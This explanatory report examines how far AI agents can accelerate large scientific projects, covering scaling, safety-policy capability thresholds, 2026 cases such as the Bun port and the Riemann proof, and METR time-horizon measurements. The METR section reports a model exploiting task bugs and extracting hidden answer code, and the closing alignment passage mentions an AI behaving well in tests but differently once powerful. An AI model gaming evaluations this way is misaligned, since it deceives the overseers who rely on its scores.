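# How far AI can speed up large scientific projects, and what that means for catastrophic-risk thresholds

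## Background on AI agents, scientific projects and risk thresholds

Large-scale novel science is work that takes many people several years and whose steps nobody can list at the start. The usual example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb during the Second World War. The search for a cure for cancer is another. AI systems already do part of the daily work of research, but it is less clear whether they could carry out a whole project of this size or speed one up many times over, and how anyone would find out in time to prepare.

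*Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes…* (Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen, 2024) lists several projects to give a sense of scale. The Manhattan Project took three years to design and produce a bomb. Thousands of people have worked on cancer for decades, which gives a lower bound on the effort a cure requires. The list also includes the Apollo programme, the Human Genome Project, the development of quantum mechanics and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. These projects differ greatly in the physical resources they need. The Manhattan Project needed factories to make its uranium and plutonium, while the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed little more than paper, and an AI might manage the second kind of project long before the first.

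Barnett and Gillen count an AI as "doing" such work if it replaces the human researchers or speeds them up dramatically, for example by a factor of 30. If the AI lets people finish thirty years of work in one year, it is doing 29/30 of the work, or about 97%. From this they infer that the AI could very likely do the rest too. That inference is a judgement that does not follow from the arithmetic, since the last 3% might be the hardest part.

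Safety policies treat an AI's ability to speed up science as a warning sign, even though it could also bring benefits such as a faster cure for cancer. When OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, revised its safety framework in April 2025, it wrote that it was "on the cusp of systems that can do new science" and that such systems would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Scientists who can develop medicines can also develop weapons, as the Manhattan Project shows. An AI that is good at research can also help build a stronger AI, because AI is itself a field of research.

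### Frontier models, scaling and agents

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Developers first train a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, to predict enormous amounts of text, correcting the numbers slightly after each error. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, people or programs score the attempts, and the training procedure makes whatever led to a high score more likely in future.

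California's legislature needed a definition of a frontier model that a court could apply, so it based the definition on the amount of computation used in training. Senate Bill 53 (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting reinforcement learning and any later modifications. A single chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do this, so developers spread the work over many thousands of chips. The amount of computation is only a proxy for ability, and a state department must consider every year whether the definition still covers the right models.

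Scaling means improving models by using more computing power, or compute, to train and run them. At first this mostly meant larger training runs on text. Developers now also put far more compute into reinforcement learning, on more and harder tasks. They also put more compute into running models, by letting them reason at length before answering and by running many copies at once. New ideas still matter, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that breakthroughs arrive years apart and that in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again.

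Better algorithms add to the effect, because they get the same performance out of less compute. Researchers therefore speak of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Simon Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, puts the two trends together. Estimates that he cites have the world's AI computing capacity doubling about every seven months, and the compute required for a given level of language-model performance halving about every eight. When two quantities grow exponentially, the growth rates of their product add up, so the doubling time T of effective compute follows from

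1/T = 1/7 + 1/8,

which gives about 3.7 months, or roughly a ninefold increase each year. The eight-month figure is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 5 to 14 months), and that alone moves the answer to anywhere between 2.9 and 4.7 months. The seven-month figure also covers all the AI chips in the world, and no single model gets all of them. Still, even the slow end of the range is fast growth.

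Whether scaling will lead all the way to large-scale novel science is disputed. Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall, but describes how it could. Chips, electricity or the connections between chips might run short. Or more compute and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, in which case the field would have to wait for a new idea.

An agent is an AI model that acts in many steps, using tools, with little or no human help. The model receives a goal and writes text. Ordinary software carries out any commands in that text, such as running a search or a program, and returns the results to the model as new input. The model then writes its next step, and the loop continues until it finishes or somebody stops it.

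Anthropic's account of its own engineering work shows how quickly coding agents changed it. Until 2025 its engineers copied short pieces of code from a chatbot and pasted them into their files. Then agents began to write and edit whole files, and by mid-2026 they ran the code themselves and handed hours of work to other agents. In one case, a routine software upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. Without being told which steps to take, Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that triggered the crash, reproduced it and confirmed a fix. But the problem had a clear end, and everything Claude needed to solve it was inside one computer system.

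Delegation between agents matters for large projects because it lets them divide the work as a laboratory does. Lermen reports that Anthropic has already run thousands of research agents in parallel, and that OpenAI wants a fully automated research system made up of many agents by 2028. He estimates that ten thousand agents would write around a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, since a strong model on current hardware writes about a thousand per second. He assumes there is enough compute for the agents' experiments as well as their reasoning. The estimate does not measure how much of this output would be good science.

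### How the idea developed

People worried about machines doing research long before any machine could. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) begins its account of these worries with the mathematician Alan Turing, who argued in 1951 that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962), who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined that engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the money, they could then build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a little more, one with that of the baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that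 point Good expected an "explosive development in science", with progress far faster than ever before and major advances in medicine every month. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

An editor of the volume added that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. The editor also suggested that human scientists might keep an advantage because they pick up clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. The example given, psychical research, is a weak one, but the point also holds for ordinary science, where hard problems may be held up by something other than a shortage of intelligence.

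Good's better-known remark came three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

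The first step is hard to fault because it follows from the definition. The explosion also requires that each improvement not make the next one too much harder to find, and Good offered little support for that. AI companies now discuss the same loop as "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help.

Good's argument begins with a machine that outperforms everyone at everything. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, began with less capable AI in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021). He described AI that could automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement, and called it PASTA, for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. PASTA could be one system or many, with some writing papers, others criticising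 designs or judging whether a result was original, and "manager" systems allocating the work.

Karnofsky argued that innovation is limited by the number of minds working on it. Computers already help with research, but people still do some essential part of it, and the human population grows slowly. Once AI could do every part, developers could run more copies, the copies would have more ideas, and some of the ideas would be cheaper ways to run still more copies. This loop would only require AI to be as good as people at making more such AI. Karnofsky also thought that the term "artificial general intelligence" brought unnecessary connotations into the debate, since something narrower would be enough. However, his definition does not state how large the speed-up must be, and a world in which science moves 20% faster is very different from one in which it moves twenty times faster.

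His colleague Ajeya Cotra connected this picture to scaling in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI…* (2022). She described an imaginary company that trains one large model by reinforcement learning on a wide variety of difficult tasks. She assumed that the method keeps working as the model grows and the tasks get harder, until the company has a "scientist model" whose copies produce decades' worth of innovation in months. Cotra called this assumption plausible but did not defend it. Her main forecast was different from the story, with slower progress and more division of labour between models.

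In January 2024, Barnett and Gillen, two Machine Intelligence Research Institute researchers writing in a personal capacity, published a report in which they defined powerful AI by its ability to do large-scale novel science. They argued that an AI with this ability will be dangerous by default if developers build it by current methods. Such science consists of what they call hard tasks, which have a huge search space, a goal defined by its outcome, and new and varied obstacles. They assume that AI will one day do such projects and ask what else must then be true of it, but they grant that the systems of early 2024 did not seem dangerously capable.

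The level of AI capability at which people start to worry has fallen since 1965. Good's threshold was a machine that surpasses everyone at everything, and Karnofsky's was a set of systems that can replace people throughout science. Barnett and Gillen's is an AI that can complete one very large project, and they state that it need not be superintelligent.

### Capability thresholds and catastrophic risk

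AI companies have since written versions of this worry into their safety policies as capability thresholds. These are levels of AI ability at which a developer says a model needs stronger safeguards, or a stronger argument that it is safe. The aim is to act before the harm appears. Anthropic's first such policy, from 2023, paired each level of ability with a set of required protections. As GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is looser and calls mainly for published analysis and strong arguments. One of its thresholds concerns AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

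OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* distinguishes two levels of capability. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open up unprecedented ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For Critical capability, safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not the company plans a release. This difference matters particularly for research ability, because a developer can use an AI to do research internally without ever selling access to it.

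Senate Bill 53 has made part of this compulsory. It requires developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, but lets them choose what those thresholds are.

These documents do not all define "catastrophic risk" the same way. Anthropic uses the term for the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". California's definition starts much lower, at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. OpenAI's *Frontier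 Governance Framework*, written to comply with such laws, uses the same two figures and notes that the company's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. A chemical attack that killed sixty people with a model's expert help would meet California's definition but fall far short of Anthropic's.

Research ability gets a threshold because of what it could lead to. A model that doubled the speed of AI research or drug discovery would not have harmed anyone just by doing so, and California's list of incidents does not include fast research. The case for a threshold therefore depends on what exactly the ability is, how researchers can measure it, and what follows once a model has it. The definition has to come first. "The scale of the Manhattan Project" describes the size of the work but doesn't identify which features would cause an AI to fail if it already handles smaller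 jobs well.

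## What makes a scientific project hard for an AI

Barnett and Gillen call a task hard only if it has all the properties in their definition, including a huge search space and varied obstacles. Being difficult for people is not enough. They add that projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project involve a lot of sequential work. An AI that took on such a project would also have to learn facts and skills it did not have when its training ended.

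The list dates from early 2024, when no AI had done anything that could test it. By the end of 2026 several had, and some of the listed properties now look like much weaker barriers than others.

### The properties of a hard task

The search space is the set of action sequences that an AI could try, and in a hard task only a tiny share of them succeed. Suppose a project consists of 20 decisions with 10 options each, and only one combination works. There are 10^20 combinations, so an AI that learns the result only at the end can't try them all. But if it can tell after each decision whether it chose correctly, it needs at most 10 × 20 = 200 attempts. Real projects fall somewhere between these extremes, so how soon an AI discovers a mistake can matter more than how many options it has.

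A task is outcome-oriented if people can describe the result they want but not the steps that lead to it. Barnett and Gillen give the example of somebody who is told to produce a cake without exact instructions and so has to work out the steps. Nobody has instructions for curing cancer, but people can write down a criterion of success, for example that a treatment removes every cancer cell from a patient's body and leaves the other cells intact and the patient otherwise unharmed.

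Novelty means that the AI has to do things it did not learn in its initial training. Barnett and Gillen say they have no precise definition, but they offer a rough scale that starts at copying training data, rises to finding new Go strategies, and ends at inventing special relativity from scratch. Go and relativity are far apart on this scale because a Go program explores a game with fixed rules and a clear winner, whereas Einstein had to give up the assumption that all observers share the same time. The mathematics that AI produced in 2026 falls somewhere between the two.

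Obstacles are diverse if they call for many different skills. An engineer building a fusion rocket has to design it, buy steel and test it, and renegotiate or switch suppliers if the steel isn't good enough. She may also run short of money or skilled colleagues. A scientist may have to sort through a debate about which data are real before choosing the next experiment. No set of prepared answers would cover all of these obstacles, so the AI has to work out new strategies as it goes and judge each one by whether it still leads to the goal. This is why Barnett and Gillen expect an AI with this ability to behave as if it were pursuing goals.

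Researchers can do some of the work in parallel, but a discovery often changes the course of a project, and later steps may depend on it. Adding more AI agents does little to speed up a series of steps when each one needs the result of the one before.

An AI has to learn during a project because the project is novel. It can look up facts that people already know, such as those in a machine's operating manual, but it has to plan experiments to discover facts that nobody knows. The same goes for skills. A model that never saw French in training could study it, but if nobody had invented differential calculus, the model would have to invent it. Barnett and Gillen say that this learning takes explicit work after the initial training, but they don't say it is impossible. Agents now do a modest version of that work by saving what they find in files and reading the files later, which leaves the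 neural network unchanged.

### A year of programming in eleven days

Barnett and Gillen give "relatively simple code" as an example of work that is economically useful but not hard in their sense. The best test of that judgement so far is the rewriting of Bun, a popular program that runs JavaScript code. Its developers had written most of it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage the computer's memory themselves, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes. Rust, another language, catches many of these mistakes before the program runs.

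*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days. He estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year. (Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025.) He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. After a trial on three files, 64 agents translated the other 1,400 or so. At least two other agents looked for faults in each agent's code, seeing only the changed lines and none of the writer's reasoning. The agents wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute, and at first none of the code worked. They fixed the errors that the Rust compiler reported, then moved on to Bun's existing test suite, which contains a million checks and does not depend on the language Bun is written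 in.

Taking eleven days instead of a year is a speed-up of about 33 in calendar time. Barnett and Gillen would count an AI as "doing" a scientific project at a factor of 30, so the port would qualify on size and speed alone. But it has few of the other properties of the projects they describe. The old code showed at every point what the new code had to do, and the compiler and tests caught many of the errors soon after the agents made them, so the port was much closer to the case with 200 attempts than to the one with 10^20. Sumner chose the procedure himself, a mechanical translation with as few changes in behaviour as possible, and the agents could do most files in parallel. They could learn what they needed to know about Bun by reading its code.

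Sumner had not foreseen at least one obstacle. About two minutes into the main run, the agents began to undo one another's work, because they shared one copy of the files and used commands that set aside or erased everyone's recent changes. Giving each agent its own copy would have filled the disk. Sumner had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid those commands, and he later divided the agents among four copies. The problem was new to this project but small, and a person noticed it and decided what to do.

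The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* says that an ordinary rewrite estimated at nine months can take two years or more, because engineers keep adding features to the old program and the new one has to catch up. Bun's rewrite took eleven days, which left far less time for the old program to change. Some of the difficulty of large projects comes from how long they take, and a fast enough AI would avoid it.

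### New proofs

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are a much better test of novelty. One of them concerns a kind of logic puzzle described in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026). The puzzle is a formula with n variables, each of which can be true or false, and the solver has to find out whether any of the 2^n possible choices of values makes the formula true. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no method can do fundamentally better than trying them all. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis said that, for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard form of the puzzle, needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the worst formulas.

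In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately proved this false. They found algorithms that take 2^(o(n)) steps, where o(n) is an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. One such exponent is n/log₂n, which is about a tenth of n when n is a thousand, a twentieth when n is a million, and an ever smaller share after that. Anthropic wrote in its paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

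These algorithms will never save time in practice. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on formulas with more than 10^10,000 variables, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm behind OpenAI's main theorem tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables or clauses. But the hypothesis made a claim about all sizes, so an algorithm that is faster only at enormous sizes still refutes it. Computer scientists had also assumed the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard, and those arguments have now lost their support.

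The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is older and far more famous. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many prime numbers lie below a number x. The hypothesis implies that the estimate is never wrong by much more than √x. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the points where a function called the zeta function equals zero lie on one particular line, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

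In the summer of 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed, but proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's zeros lie where the hypothesis places them, up from the previous best of 41.6%. Anthropic said it did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis itself. In October an AI proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and human experts have worked through that argument, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

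Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. At Alpöge's direction, he and Claude tried to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided the search to the right counterpart of that setting. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me". He describes tens of surprising contributions, including Claude's answer to how long a central chain of constructions should be. His timeline of the advances runs about six weeks, from an OpenAI announcement on 6 October to 16 November.

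This project has most of the properties on Barnett and Gillen's list. Its goal specified only an outcome, since nobody knew the steps. The search space was vast, and generations of mathematicians had searched it without success. The argument contains new ideas, though it descends from a known proof of a related theorem. The advances also built on one another. The project falls short on diversity because it did not involve suppliers, laboratory equipment or patients. Its range was still huge for a mathematician: one number theorist quoted in Torres's digest of reactions (2026, in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*) remarks that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The project also had an expert choosing its direction, whereas the work on the 3-SAT algorithm apparently did not.

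The size of the project is less clear. The proof takes up 17 million lines of code, and Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. But Alpöge expects others to simplify it massively, and length is a poor measure of labour. Nobody knows how many years people would have needed without AI. Forecasts on the website Metaculus don't help answer this. In July, forecasters there expected a proof in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they still expected it in 2035.

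### What a proof checker adds

The code is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so people could trust the proof even though nobody had read it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the result one day after its release. Volunteers confirmed that the code compiles and that its final theorem is the Riemann hypothesis, stated in wording that experts had already vetted. Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules passed.

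Another proof of the same hypothesis became public on the day of Alpöge's announcement, in a 940-page draft by the mathematician Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI or Lean. Torres notes that an expert had already been reading it for months. Within hours of its release, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. So people are slow to check ordinary mathematical prose, although AI is speeding that up too.

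A proof checked in Lean guarantees that the theorem is true, but not that anyone's explanation of it is correct. Torres describes a paper on OpenAI's result about the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow. In it, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the accompanying written proof.

Fast, exact checking also helps in finding a proof. An agent that writes in Lean learns at once whether a step is valid, and a developer can use the same signal to score attempts during reinforcement learning. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Barnett and Gillen worked, expects the methods behind the proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including the improvement of AI itself. This seems plausible for work with quick tests. However, Lean checks only whether a step is valid, not whether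 it leads anywhere useful. Alpöge's guidance helped with choosing useful steps. Outside mathematics, checking whether a step is valid can itself take months.

### Rediscovering general relativity

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of novelty at the far end of Barnett and Gillen's scale. He would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915 (The Free Press Journal, October 2026).

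By 1911 physicists had many of the ingredients of general relativity. They had special relativity, and Einstein had argued that a person in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds a century faster than Newton's theory predicts. Nobody had yet combined these into the idea that gravity is the curvature of space and time, or found the equations that describe it.

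A model that passed Hassabis's test would have made what RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) calls a conceptual discovery, one that people can understand when it is put into words and then build on. The commentary contrasts this with computational discoveries, such as AlphaFold's predictions of how proteins fold, which solved an extremely difficult but well-understood problem. The difference matters especially in physics. Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* (October 2025) describes a model that could predict how a planet orbits a star but could not reproduce the laws behind the orbit. A model that passed Hassabis's test would have worked out the laws itself, provided that its training data contained no later text.

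Passing the test would be weak evidence that a model could run a project with thousands of people and a supply chain. The examiners know that an answer exists and that a person could reach it from what was known at the time. If they ask for a theory of gravity that fits with special relativity, they have already chosen the problem, and choosing it was part of Einstein's achievement. The project was also small. It took Einstein about four more years, with some help from mathematicians, and he needed no laboratory.

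Failing would not prove much either. Far less text survives from before 1912 than developers now use to train a frontier model, so the model might fail only because it had too little to learn from. Many large projects also do not need an idea of this kind. Scientists had discovered nuclear fission before the Manhattan Project began, and much of the remaining work was a long series of very different problems in physics, chemistry and engineering. An AI might be able to solve those problems even if it could never come up with general relativity.

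### Can anyone say what counts as novel?

The RAND commentary also objects to settling such matters with a discovery, arguing that "useful" and "novel" are "unexpectedly fuzzy and subjective" in practice. An AI can easily produce a correct new result by chaining together a few known facts. Finding one that matters is harder, and researchers decide what matters partly by taste and fashion. Even when they agree, they may not be able to tell how much credit the AI deserves. The commentary therefore predicted years of argument and doubted that an indisputable case would arrive soon.

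The Riemann proof came 17 months later and is close to being that case. Mathematicians had called the problem important for more than a century, so nobody could say that it was trivial or that the AI had picked an easy target. The commentary had suggested that pure mathematics might come first, because computers can verify its theorems. Its point about credit has held up better, since Alpöge's account leaves room for different views of what Claude would have done without him. People have also barely begun to understand the idea behind the proof and build on it.

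Defining hard tasks by their properties helps because people can assess those properties without agreeing on whether the result is beautiful or important. The properties include whether somebody fixed the goal in advance, whether anyone could have listed the steps, and how many different skills the work needed. A refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, for example, is useless in practice but very important in theory, and people can apply the definition to it whichever of these they care about more.

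Novelty remains vague, however, and as defined it depends on the AI's training as well as the task. Barnett and Gillen's list of very large projects includes Fermat's Last Theorem. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Riemann Hypothesis Proof Using Claude* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic has produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and a model today can learn from his ideas, so proving the theorem is a far less novel task for the model than it was for him. The properties also don't cover who did the work, so somebody still has to record what the person and the AI each contributed.

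### Size, novelty, diversity and checkability

Barnett and Gillen treat their properties together because the projects they have in mind have all of them. The cases from 2026 have only some of them, and also show the importance of checkability, which is not on the list. A task is checkable if people can find out quickly and reliably whether an attempt has worked. A task can be outcome-oriented without being checkable. A cure for cancer, for example, has a clear criterion of success, but doctors may have to follow patients for years to find out whether a treatment meets it.

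| Task | Size | Novelty | Diversity | Checkability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port of Bun | A small team for a year | Low | Low, all software | High: compiler and existing tests |
| Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Unknown | High | Low | High: proof checker |
| Proving the Riemann hypothesis | Unknown, but generations had tried | High | Low, all mathematics | High: proof checker |
| General relativity from 1911 | One physicist for about four years | Very high | Low | High, because examiners know the answer |
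| Manhattan Project | Many thousands of people for three years | High | Very high | Final test decisive but very costly |
| Cure for cancer | Thousands of people for decades so far | High | Very high | Clear criterion, slow trials |

The ratings of novelty and diversity are rough judgements, and Barnett and Gillen's own examples would vary in a similar way. The Human Genome Project was enormous, but once the sequencing methods worked, much of the work was repeating them on different stretches of DNA. Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was highly novel, but he worked on it mostly alone.

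All four tasks at the top of the table are low in diversity and high in checkability. AI has now done three of them, which together cover great size and great novelty. These successes are weak evidence that an AI would succeed at the Manhattan Project, because the three tasks did not test it on varied obstacles with slow or costly feedback. They also don't show that it would fail.

Barnett and Gillen place research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, among the hard tasks. They expect it to need new mathematics, large experiments and a lot of engineering. They describe the goal as a more powerful AI that people are confident will do what they direct it to do and will choose not to disempower humanity. People can check fairly easily whether a new AI is more powerful. But they have no equivalent of Lean for checking that it will follow directions and not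 disempower humanity, and an AI that behaves well in every test might still behave differently once it has the power to do harm.

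## Why success on short tasks does not settle success on long projects

Large projects consist of smaller jobs, and AI agents can already do many jobs that take a skilled person a day or more. A project of 1,000 hours contains as much work as 125 eight-hour jobs. Whether an agent that can do eight hours of work can also finish the project depends mostly on what happens to the mistakes made along the way. The best data come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced a measure called the time horizon.

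### How METR measures time horizons

METR's 2026 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. (If one person succeeds in two hours and another in eight, the task counts as four hours long.) An agent makes six separate attempts at each task.

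For each agent METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. On this curve the odds of success fall steadily as the tasks get longer:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

Here p is the probability of success, t is how long the task takes a human, and β is how steeply p falls as t grows. When t equals h the odds are even, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds are four to one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 1, so doubling the length of a task halved the odds of success.

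METR's time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and the AI agent usually works several times faster. The people METR times are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. Someone who knew the project might be much faster. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where fixing one problem exposes another and the engineer needs to remember what has already failed.

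### Current horizons and how fast they grow

In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and estimated its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval is wide because METR's test suite has few long tasks, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on 5 of those. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solve so much of it that it can barely measure the differences between them.

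Cheating can also make a model's estimated time horizon hard to interpret, as it did when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model exploited bugs or broke a task's rules more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these runs. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used only five tasks and focused on long, difficult ones.

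In a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appears to be the latest leader. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles about every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours and the trend continues, in about 17 months the task length will reach 1,000 hours, which is still only half a year's work for one person.

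The growth of time horizons has sped up. METR found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. These doubling times are more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals.

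However, the same proportional increase in task length can represent different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and estimated how hard each task was for AI. Difficulty barely rose as task length increased from 2 to 30 minutes, then climbed steeply. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows how difficulty changes between 40 hours and 1,000.

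### The constant-hazard model

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, asked why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't do a sixteen-hour one by working through two eight-hour tasks in a row. His answer, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), borrows from the statistics of survival. The hazard is the chance of failing in the next moment, given that nothing has gone wrong so far. If the hazard stays constant for each minute of human working time, the probability of success is

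p = 2^(−t/h)

and h is a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. The formula also fixes the 80% horizon at ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the ratio was about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of steps in which one failure ruins the whole, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

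Ord's formula fits Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, much worse. METR's table put the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes. From that 50% horizon, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 3 hours 50 minutes. So Opus 4.6 failed at short tasks more often than a 12-hour half-life implies.

Some of this may be noise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour figure. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the trend, noted that some METR staff also suspected noise in the recent 50% estimates. But if the 80% figure is right, the 50% horizon would have to be about 3 hours 40 minutes for the formula to hold, which is below Cotra's interval.

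The hazard may instead fall as the agent works. An agent that misunderstands a task may fail early, while one that has got through the first few hours probably has a sound plan. Ord came to favour a falling hazard in 2026, after other researchers fitted more flexible curves to the data.

The tasks may also differ in how hard they are for the agent. Suppose an agent always succeeds at half of all tasks, however long they are, and has a constant hazard with a half-life of 1.6 hours on the rest. It then succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 1 hour 10 minutes and almost exactly 50% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. These match Opus 4.6's 80% and 50% time horizons, although the hazard never changes during any task. Real results show some of this pattern. According to METR, on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and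 had mixed results on the rest.

Which explanation is right cannot be determined from the success curve alone. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve like Opus 4.6's can arise whether the hazard falls, stays constant or rises during a task, if the tasks differ in the right way.

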